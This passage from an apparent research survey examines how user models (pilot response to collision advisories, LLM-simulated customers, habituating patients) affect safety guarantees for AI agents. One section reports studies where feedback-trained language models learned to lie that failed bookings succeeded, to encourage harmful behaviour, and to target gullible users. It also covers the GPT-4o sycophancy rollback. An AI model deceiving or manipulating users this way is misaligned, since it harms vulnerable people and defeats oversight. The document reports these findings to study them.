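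The transition function T models the pilot's response to advisories. Earlier versions of the method assumed that the pilot always responds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer instead gave a pilot who has not yet responded a 1/6 chance of starting each second, which makes the average delay five seconds. They also modelled changes of advisory in two ways. In one model, the pilot follows the new advisory with probability 1/4 and otherwise ignores all further advisories. In the other, a pilot who was following the old advisory continues to follow it with probability 3/4 each second. The system cannot observe the pilot's decision, so it assigns probabilities to the possible decisions and updates them from the aircraft's vertical speed.

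They simulated half a million encounters. The table gives near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Simulated pilot | Tables for a pilot who always responds | Tables for a pilot who may stop responding | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always responds | 5.8 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| May lag behind a change | 9.3 | 6.5 | 20.6 |
| May stop responding | 14.0 | 7.2 | 26.9 |

The tables built for a pilot who always responds had a 61% higher rate of near collisions when the pilot could lag, and a 142% higher rate when the pilot could stop responding. Allowing for an unreliable pilot made almost no difference when the pilot was reliable, as the difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the simulation's error.

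The test is good evidence for including uncertainty in a user model, but every simulated pilot came from one of the three models, so it could not show whether real pilots resemble any of them. In both of the 2011 models, a pilot who sees the same advisory for 15 seconds has about a 94% chance of starting to respond. Radar data suggest that this is much too high.

### What counts as a response

*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) analysed 80,955 encounters, recorded by US radars between 2008 and 2016, in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots responded in 56% of these encounters, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways, where advisories are often unnecessary.

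A pilot is counted as having responded if the aircraft reaches at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. An aircraft already descending at 700 feet per minute when it receives a "descend" advisory can meet this test even if the pilot does nothing. The recorded response rate to "descend" was 99.98% among aircraft on parallel approaches that were already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, with the other aircraft less than a nautical mile away. The rate was 29% when the advisory required the pilot to reverse the aircraft's vertical motion. So the 56% includes both pilots who followed the advisory and pilots whose aircraft were already moving as it required.

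An analysis of 1,176 advisories in European airspace and a survey of 3,800 pilots, both cited in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, give quite different figures.

| Evidence | What counts as not following | Share not followed |
|---|---|---|
| US radar, climb and descend advisories | Not reaching 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 44% |
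| European radar, climb and descend advisories | No response, or the wrong direction, at 8 seconds | 27% |
| European radar, all first advisories | No response, or the wrong direction, at 8 seconds | 10% |
| Survey of pilots | Pilots' own reports | About 11% |

A designer could cite one of these sources for a response probability of 0.56 and another for 0.9. The European analysis also separates out weak responses, in which the pilot turns the right way but too slowly or too gently. These made up 31% of cases, and at least some of them would qualify as full responses under the US definition.

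In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, written for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) graded radar records by two methods. They concluded that pilots often do not fly advisories correctly. They also found that every day some aircraft fly in core European airspace with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that warns of traffic without issuing advisories. A model of how pilots respond to advisories does not cover these flights.

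The older assumptions were partly right. In a small set of 79 advisories recorded on board aircraft of four European airlines, the average delay before a first response was close to the assumed five seconds, although most pilots manoeuvred more gently than assumed. The standard model seems to describe pilots who respond fairly well, but it leaves out those who don't.

Ignoring an advisory is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite US data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may also have good reason to stay on course. A safety guarantee depends on how often pilots respond in encounters that would otherwise end in a collision, and that rate could be higher or lower than the average.

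### How a correct average can understate the risk

Londner and Moss tried to estimate how response varies between encounters. They built a table of response probabilities based on five features: whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's vertical motion, whether the runways are parallel, whether the advisory is to climb or descend, the distance between the aircraft, and the vertical speed.

Across nearly four million simulated encounters, this table gave a higher collision risk than a model that assigned every pilot the same 66% chance of responding, which was the table's average for those encounters. The risk was 21% higher when both aircraft had TCAS and 11% higher when only one did.

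This is because, according to the table, pilots are less likely to respond in the encounters where responding helps most. Suppose half of encounters are harmless and the other half end in a near collision unless the pilot responds. If pilots respond in 80% of the harmless encounters and 52% of the dangerous ones, the average response rate is 66%. A model that uses only this average predicts that 34% of the dangerous encounters end in a near collision, but the true figure is 48%. Averaging understates the risk here, whereas replacing two types of user with their average overstated it in the medication example. A designer therefore can't assume that averaging will overstate the risk.

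The more detailed table is based on radar recordings, which contain very few encounters that would have ended in a near collision without TCAS. Some of its lowest response rates come from aircraft on parallel paths, whose pilots probably had each other in sight, but the simulation applied the same rates to aircraft flying head-on towards each other. If pilots respond more often when the danger is real, the table overstates the risk. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch, and more recordings of ordinary flights would not remove it.

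The table also poorly predicts what an individual pilot will do. Its root-mean-square error is 0.39, compared with about 0.50 for always predicting 56%. Both figures come from the encounters Londner and Moss used to build the table, so its error on new encounters could be larger.

### Certifying the model as well as the software

The 2023 simulations compared TCAS II with a development version of ACAS Xa. When all pilots responded in the standard way and sensor errors were normal, ACAS Xa resulted in 11% to 13% fewer near collisions than TCAS II in encounters where aircraft changed their vertical speed. But pilots who did not respond had a much larger effect than the choice of system. Pilot behaviour contributed most to the remaining risk, ahead of the type of encounter and sensor errors.

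Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. One group of simulated encounters involved turning aircraft that would have had a near collision without either system. When both pilots responded, TCAS II failed in about 0.2% of these encounters and ACAS Xa in about 0.005%. Suppose each pilot independently has a 10% chance of ignoring all advisories. Both would then ignore them in 1% of encounters, where neither system can help. That is five times the failure rate of TCAS II and 200 times that of ACAS Xa.

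The usual way to include non-response in validation studies omits this case. It calculates the probability of a near collision as

P = R × P(both pilots respond) + (1 − R) × P(one pilot does not respond)

where R is the response probability and the two terms on the right are near-collision probabilities. The formula has no term for two pilots who both ignore their advisories.

Certifiers therefore have good reason to examine the user model itself. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the model it is given. An inspector who checks the resulting tables can confirm that the computer solved the problem correctly, but not that the model describes real pilots. Simulation may not reveal a mismatch either, because most validation studies use a standard pilot who responds to every advisory after a fixed delay. If the designers made similar assumptions, the same mistake about pilots could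 affect both the design and the tests and go unnoticed.

Londner and Moss give an example of what such a mistake could do. A system might choose "climb" because climbing is safer under the standard pilot model, although real pilots are more likely to follow "descend". An inspector who looked only at the software would find nothing wrong. To examine the model, the inspector would have to ask which data its response probabilities came from, how its designers defined a response, which situations the data covered, and how well the model predicted new cases.

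A regulator could reply that the standard pilot model describes how pilots are required to respond, not how they will. International procedures require pilots to follow an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. On this view, the certificate covers pilots who follow the rules, and airlines must train their pilots to do so. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it protects passengers only if pilots comply, so someone still has to measure how often they do. A reminder service cannot make the same argument, because it cannot require a forgetful patient to behave like the model.

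### Customers played by language models

Developers of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the user, and rarely write down a table of response probabilities. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer receives private instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and writes messages to the agent. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

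The simulated customer is also a user model, one whose response probabilities are implicit. An agent's success rate with it estimates Pr(success; π, M), where M is the simulator. The studies below test whether a probability estimated with a simulator holds for real people, which a safety guarantee would require, but they do not prove any guarantees.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2 (an OpenAI model from late 2025), completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

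The simulated customers were easier to serve. One human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" when asked for a name and postcode. GPT-4o, which simulated the customers, answered in polite full sentences and finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all the tasks, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's.

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into a similarity score from 0 to 100. For each measured feature of behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, the score is

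100 × 2 × min(m, h) ÷ (m + h)

where m is the simulator's value and h is the human value. GPT-4o's politeness scores 48 by this formula. The other two comparisons cover task outcomes and the ratings that customers gave the agent. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score, at 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

| Comparison with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Another group of people |
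|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 45.1 | 31.5 | 87.4 |
| Sharing of information | 86.6 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 72.4 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Average | 76.0 | 71.2 | 92.7 |

GPT-4o writes much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 does, but its task outcomes are slightly closer to those of people. A guarantee about outcomes depends more on how closely the outcomes match, so the gap between the writing scores, 76.0 and 92.7, is a poor guide to how far off such a guarantee would be.

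GPT-4o's outcome score of 90.4 means that the agent's success rate with it differed from the rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across groups of similarly difficult tasks. Even between separate groups of people, the agent's success rates differed by 8.1 points. A study of this size is therefore too small to establish whether a simulator is accurate enough to support a limit of 5%.

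As with pilots, the results depend on what is measured. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A guarantee on one measure of success would therefore not hold for the other.

The human baseline may itself be too favourable. Participants played a role instead of making requests of their own. An automated check removed conversations in which they had played it badly, whereas a real company has to serve even customers who misunderstand their own request.

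### Which people the simulator resembles

Differences between people can matter as much as the difference between people and simulators. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested retail tasks from τ-bench with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the differences between groups are still informative.

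The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with US participants. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Changing the simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% across all 115 retail tasks. Comparing these rates with the agent's 45.2% success rate with US participants would be misleading, because the human participants did only 18 of the tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose those 18 so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the simulated average 50%. The simulator therefore overestimated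 success with US participants by about five points on average.

The errors were larger at particular levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance may explain some of the first gap, because Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty with only five runs per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing all five runs.

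Averaged over difficulty levels, the simulator's error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Both groups worked on the same pool of tasks, so chance in choosing the tasks does not explain the difference. A limit checked with this simulator could therefore hold for the first group and fail for the second, much as a limit on average risk can leave careless patients unprotected.

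Simulators can also lead designers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent alone was responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. Failures with people usually came from the customer, for instance from misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. An agent must cope with these mistakes to be safe with real users.

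### Simulators that break their own instructions

A simulator may also fail to play the customer the designer described. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing seven simulators on 375 tasks in telecoms, air travel, retail and banking, with GPT-5.5 (2026) as the agent throughout. For each task, a language model turned the customer's private instructions into a checklist, and a conversation passed only if the simulator met every item that applied.

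The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

Early disclosure hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations, agents made 1.06 fewer calls to their software tools on average when the customer disclosed too much. An agent trained with such customers would receive full reward without learning to gather information. Similarly, a reminder agent trained with simulated patients who always volunteer that they have taken their pill might never learn to ask.

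Jain and Sandhu stress that following instructions is different from resembling a person. One simulator falsely reported switching off a phone's Airplane Mode. This broke its instructions, but a real customer might do the same, and a patient might wrongly say they had taken a pill. A simulator that never made false claims would follow its instructions better but would be a poor test of safety.

The checklist misses some failures too. In the telecom tasks, a mechanical check found 54 conversations in which the simulator had skipped a required action, and 23 of them had passed every checklist item that applied.

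### Better models or more trials

Both fields offer some support for the idea that better models will close the gap. In the 2011 simulations, near collisions with pilots who stopped responding fell by roughly half when the system allowed for such pilots. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated customers to be less polite could reduce the error for the groups the simulator had represented worst. Simulators trained on a large, separate collection of human conversations might do better still. A designer can also use a wider uncertainty set to cover the remaining error, though this makes the agent more cautious.

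So far, however, making simulators more human has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The average error in task outcomes grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Four models specially trained to imitate people or play characters scored only 46.9 to 67.2 overall.

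It is unclear how wide the set must be. A set containing all 31 simulators would span the agent's 63.6% success rate with people, since some simulators gave higher rates and others lower. But all four specially trained models gave lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor role-playing rather than realism. Neither agreement among many simulators nor a wide spread between them shows that real users fall inside the set.

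For now, any claim about people still requires trials with people, though better user models could make those trials smaller. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller selection of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases.

Designers could test whether a user model is good enough to replace some of these trials by checking its predictions. Before a trial, the designer would freeze the model and record the violation rate it predicts for a policy that wasn't used to build it, both overall and for each important group of users. New participants would then use the agent, and the designer would compare the results with the predictions. The test should use several different policies, because a model can be accurate for one agent and wrong for another. If the predictions were repeatedly accurate to within the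 margin that the guarantee allows, there would be a good case for relying on the model between occasional checks. If a new error appeared with each new agent, every agent would need its own trial.

The size of such a trial depends on how rare the violation is. If a simulator predicts a success rate of 77.8% and the true rate is 63.6%, about 75 independent conversations give an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. If a model predicts that 4% of courses include a double dose and the true figure is 6%, the same test needs about 850 courses. Near collisions between aircraft are so rare that no trial could include enough of them. A test of a pilot model would instead have to compare predicted and recorded responses to advisories, giving most weight to the encounters that came closest to a collision.

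## Do users change in response to the agent?

The guarantee can fail even after a trial shows that a user model predicts responses accurately, because using the agent may change how people respond to it. Suppose the risk of a double dose is 0.004 for the first prompt and grows by 5% with each later prompt. The plan with 12 prompts then has a total risk of 6.2% instead of 4.7%, and the 5% limit allows only ten prompts.

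Users can change through habituation, adaptation or influence. Habituation means that repeated prompts lose their effect or start to annoy people. Adaptation means that people come to rely on the agent or work around it. For example, a patient may stop setting an alarm or mute the phone. Influence occurs when a policy rewarded for users' reactions learns to change those reactions, whether or not the change is good for the users.

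### Changes that a POMDP can represent

A POMDP can describe a user who changes, provided that the rules of change are fixed and known. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, model habituation this way. Each kind of message has a state x, which changes by a known function h:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, whether the agent sent the message at time t)

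The expected benefit of a message depends on x and on an unknown constant that the agent has to learn.

In an invented example, x = 1 means that a prompt has its full effect. After a day with a prompt, x falls to 0.8x, and after a day without one, it becomes 0.8x + 0.2. If the agent prompts every day, the effect fades towards zero. If it prompts every second day, each prompt eventually has 56% of its full effect, so the average daily benefit is 28% of a first prompt's benefit. Prompting every third day gives 25%. An agent that knows h can work out when to stay silent.

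Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total shortfall relative to an agent that knows everything grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that h never magnifies the difference between two states. A user whose irritation causes further irritation would break this assumption.

### When the rules depend on the policy

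A POMDP cannot represent a user whose response probabilities depend on the policy itself. Suppose an old reminder service prompts users to take a pill at fixed hours, and one prompt in five reaches someone who has already taken it. Users know this and check the pill box, so only 2% of these mistaken prompts lead to a second pill. The probability that a prompt leads to a second pill is therefore 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004.

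A new service uses a sensor, and only one prompt in 50 is mistaken. If users kept their old habits, the risk per prompt would fall to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But users read in a leaflet that the service prompts only people who have missed a dose, so they stop checking, and half of the mistaken prompts now lead to a second pill. The risk per prompt is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Over 12 prompts, the risk is 11%, while the designer predicted 0.5%.

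In a POMDP, the response to an action depends on the user's state and the action, regardless of which policy chose it. Here, even the first prompt from the new service is riskier than an identical prompt from the old one, because users expect something different from the new policy. If users instead came to trust the service by receiving accurate prompts, the designer could still use a POMDP by adding trust to the hidden state, but would need to know how trust grows.

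This difference also affects certification from old records. Importance weighting assumes that users respond with the same probabilities under both policies. This assumption still holds if a response depends on the prompts the user has already received, so weighting whole runs can account for habituation. The assumption fails in the leaflet example, and collecting more records of the old service would not help.

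### Optimal and stable policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a general model of such cases, for agents that see the full state. Each policy π produces its own environment M(π), with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Let V(π′; M(π)) be the expected total reward of policy π′ in the environment that π produces. A policy π is then:

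- performatively optimal if no other policy π′ has a V(π′; M(π′)) higher than V(π; M(π));
- performatively stable if no other policy π′ has a V(π′; M(π)) higher than V(π; M(π)).

The optimal policy accounts for its own effect on the environment, while a stable policy is the best response to the environment it has already produced.

In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. If ε is 0.2 and the agent always chooses b, both actions yield 0.5, so the agent has no reason to change and the policy is stable. If it chooses a a quarter of the time, a yields 0.45 and b yields 0.55, for an average of 0.525. This is the optimal policy, but an agent retrained on the new rewards would drop a, and its average reward would return to 0.5.

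A stable policy makes certification easier because retraining leaves it unchanged, so records made under it describe the environment in which it will continue to run. But it can be stable and unsafe, for example if its users have stopped checking their pill boxes. The chance constraint must therefore hold in the environment that the policy produces:

Pr(a violation at any step; π, M(π)) ≤ δ

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly with the policy and the objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about two million. If each step earns at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so the penalty would almost entirely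 determine the policy. Retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption and lets the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture for each run. The agent can then always reach local stability, which weights possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state. It cannot always reach global stability, which compares the mixture with every other policy, because another policy may do better in states that the deployed ones rarely visit.

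*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that earlier work settled for stable policies when better ones may exist. Whether the optimal policy is really better depends on the reward. If the reward is users' ratings, the optimal policy may be the one that makes users easiest to please. A stable policy can also influence users by exploiting the way its actions change a user's state during a run.

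### Fading responses in health trials

Mobile-health trials provide good evidence that responses fade. In a micro-randomised trial, a program randomly sends or withholds a prompt many times for each person, so researchers can estimate the effect of a prompt at each stage of the trial.

The first HeartSteps trial sent activity suggestions to 44 adults over six weeks. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the program sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 at each of five times a day. At the start, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 167, or 66%. Over the whole trial, the average increase was 35 steps, and by day 29 the researchers could not detect any effect of walking suggestions. A model fitted to the first days would have overstated the average benefit almost fivefold.

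*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with 93 students, also found that the messages' effect on steps decreased with time. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) names habituation and the burden of receiving messages as possible reasons for such a decline. The cause matters because a bored user might respond to new wording while an annoyed one might delete the app, but the decline alone does not show which cause is responsible.

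Later versions of HeartSteps used reinforcement learning to choose when to send suggestions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports pilot results in which eight participants took an average of 125 more steps per half hour than in a first week without suggestions. The pilot had no control group, so other changes after the first week could explain the increase. *Did we personalize?* (2023) studies data from 91 HeartSteps users and raises another possibility, that chance in an algorithm's random choices makes it look as if it has learned what suits a person when it has not.

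In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked for this in Oralytics, a system that prompts people to brush their teeth. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, and 72 had usable data. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, based partly on how many the person had received in the past week. The researchers then ran the algorithm 500 times in simulations where prompts had no benefit in a given situation, and compared what it appeared to learn there with what it appeared to learn in the real trial.

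| Time | Recent brushing | Prompts sent in the past week | Opened the app the day before | What the algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of occasions | No | A prompt helps |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of occasions | Yes | A prompt does not help |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of occasions | No | Apparent benefit, probably chance |

The clear benefit appeared where the person had received few prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But that situation also differs from the other two in time of day, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recent prompts.

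Reliance on the agent is hard to detect in a micro-randomised trial because it can make prompts look more effective. Suppose a patient takes 80% of doses before using a reminder service. After months of prompts on half of the days, the patient takes 90% of doses on days with a prompt and 60% on days without one. This difference suggests that prompts add 30 percentage points, but the patient now takes only 75% of doses overall, down from 80%. A control group that never used the service would reveal this drop. Oralytics had no such group, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes.

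A follow-up trial does have one. Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists 230 participants and planned dates from January 2026 to September 2027. The coaching lasts 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. *Smart Toothbrushes and AI-Assisted Oral Hygiene Monitoring* reports that most trials of smart toothbrushes last 12 weeks or less.

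HeartSteps II lasted a year, but *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analysed only ten participants, chosen partly because they had less than 40% missing data. That limit makes sense for fitting a detailed model, but it could exclude people who lost interest. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that missing responses can be a sign of disengagement.

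### Rewarding the agent for users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied influence by training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model was Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful temptations, such as drug use, and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to give it.

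Williams and colleagues then repeated the second experiment with only some users rewarding harmful encouragement. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. It identified them from background details implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still targeted them when the details did not say that the users were gullible.

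The average rating shows why a small group can be enough:

average rating = 0.98 × (rating from other users) + 0.02 × (rating from susceptible users)

If the model can tell susceptible users from others, it can maximise each group's average rating separately. A smaller susceptible group provides less training data, but the policy with the highest overall average rating still exploits those users.

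A model that harmed every susceptible user and nobody else would have an average violation rate of 2%, which is within a 5% limit. This harm occurs because the model can identify susceptible users, whereas careless patients in the medication example face a higher risk because the agent cannot identify them. Ordinary testing may miss the harm, since a random sample of 59 users has a 30% chance of including no susceptible ones. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

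The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them instead.

The experiments involved no real users, and the targeting result comes from a single setting. They show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does in deployed systems. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study in which real people were advised by GPT-4o-based advisers with a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% would have chosen that option anyway, a fivefold increase in the odds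 raises the share to 56%. These advisers were given their objective directly, so the study does not show whether training on ratings would produce the same behaviour.

OpenAI completed the release of an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April, after users received it badly and its own monitoring looked worrying. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

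Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its account gives no measurements that isolate the effect of the ratings. The account does show that asking whether users like a model is a weak test when training has rewarded the model for being liked. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

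The later account also describes a form of adaptation, in which people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. Tests based on last year's usage can therefore miss uses that matter now.

### Modelling the change

A designer can model how users change in response to the agent. This works for habituation if the designer knows how responses fade and recover. Otherwise, dynamic uncertainty covers any change that stays within the uncertainty set, but it makes the agent more cautious. The set must also include every response that the new policy might cause, even those nobody has seen under the old one.

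A designer could also assume a limit on how far users' responses shift when the policy changes. If each response distribution shifts by at most ε, then by the earlier bound the risk over T prompts rises by at most T × ε. In the leaflet example, the predicted risk of 0.5% over 12 prompts leaves room for a shift of 0.0038 per prompt, but the actual shift was 0.0096. The designer could not have learned from records of the old service that the assumed limit was too low.

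To limit influence on users, the designer could change the agent's objective by penalizing it for moving users away from the state they would have reached under a harmless policy, or by excluding rewards it gains by changing users. Williams and colleagues doubt that existing proposals of this kind are enough without unrealistic assumptions. The penalty requires a way to measure the user's state and predict what it would have been under the harmless policy. Someone must also decide which changes are harmful, because a reminder service that helps a patient form a good habit changes the patient too. Like a penalty for double doses, the penalty for changing users does not by itself limit the probability of harm.

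### Renewing the guarantee

Alternatively, the guarantee can expire after a fixed period, and the operator can renew it only if recent records still support it. This requires no theory of how users change, but it assumes that they change slowly compared with the period, that the records reveal the harm, and that the operator has a safe fallback.

The same risk limit has to cover all renewals together. A 5% limit for each month would allow a 46% risk over a year. Keeping the yearly risk to 5% means limiting each month's risk to about 0.43%. Certifying that monthly limit with 95% confidence takes about 700 month-long courses without a double dose, compared with 59 for a monthly limit of 5%.

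Detecting a change also takes many records. If the risk per prompt doubles from 0.004 to 0.008, an operator needs about 2,300 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, and about 18 of those prompts will lead to a double dose. At 12 prompts per user per month, 200 users would receive that many in a month, but a single user would take 16 years. Such monitoring can therefore protect a population but not a person who changes in an unusual way.

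The records should include an outcome that the agent gets no reward for changing. Users' ratings would be a poor choice, since participants whose advisers had hidden objectives still rated those advisers as helpful. A regular pill count would be better, provided the agent's reward did not depend on it.

Existing monitoring systems mostly check that the algorithm runs as intended, not whether users change in response to it. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes automatic monitoring of this kind for Oralytics. If the system could not prepare a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. This is reasonable for toothbrushing, but a medication reminder system would need to send nothing or have a nurse call instead.

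### What long-run data could settle

A long trial could help a designer choose between modelling and renewal. The designer would randomly assign people to several policies, including one with no prompts, and follow them for a year or more. Some participants would switch policies halfway through, to show whether old habits return. The designer would fit a model of change to the first few months of data and use it to predict the later months, including responses to a policy left out of the fitting data.

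If the predictions were accurate, modelling the change would be better, because the agent could then plan for it. If they failed but the violation rate changed slowly, renewal would be better. Researchers could test whether responses depend on the policy itself by sending two groups the same prompts but describing the service differently to each, as the leaflet did. A difference between the groups' first responses would show that a model based only on past prompts is incomplete.

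If users changed substantially within a single renewal period and the model did not predict the change, neither method would support a guarantee about outcomes. The designer would then need a safeguard that works however users change, such as a dispenser that will not release a second dose.

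## Can guarantees be computed without making the agent useless?

Even if the set of user models is accurate and users' behavior stays within it, a designer has to find a policy. The computation may be too slow, or no general method may exist. The computation may also succeed but return a policy that never sends a prompt, because no other policy meets the limit.

### What a computer can decide

Computer scientists classify problems by how the necessary time or memory grows with the size of the input:

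- A problem is decidable if some program gives the right answer to every instance in finite time.
- A problem is in polynomial time if some program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. In linear time, doubling the input doubles the running time.
- A problem is in both NP and coNP if every answer, yes or no, has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
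- A problem is in PSPACE if some program solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time.
- A problem is in EXPTIME if some program solves it in exponential time, so that each extra state might double the running time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Every method for an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time on some inputs.

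*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves where robust POMDPs fall in this scheme. It assumes a rectangular uncertainty set with finitely many corners for each state and action, and lets nature choose again at every step. The table shows how hard it is to determine whether any policy can avoid violations forever.

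| Guarantee | The agent sees the full state | Part of the state is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Surely safe | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost surely safe | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Safe with at least a given probability | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |

If the agent sees the full state, the removal procedure for building a shield can work directly on states and removes each state at most once. For a given probability, neither the agent nor nature needs memory, so a policy that meets the limit is a short proof that the limit can be met, and a choice by nature that defeats every policy is a short proof that it can't. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists for this case.

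If part of the state is hidden, sure safety depends on the support of the agent's belief, which is the set of states it considers possible. A model with 10 states has up to 1,023 supports, and one with 65 states has up to 37 billion billion. A program can in principle check them all, since the number is finite. Not every instance is slow, and Junges and colleagues got a result quickly for a maze with 65 states.

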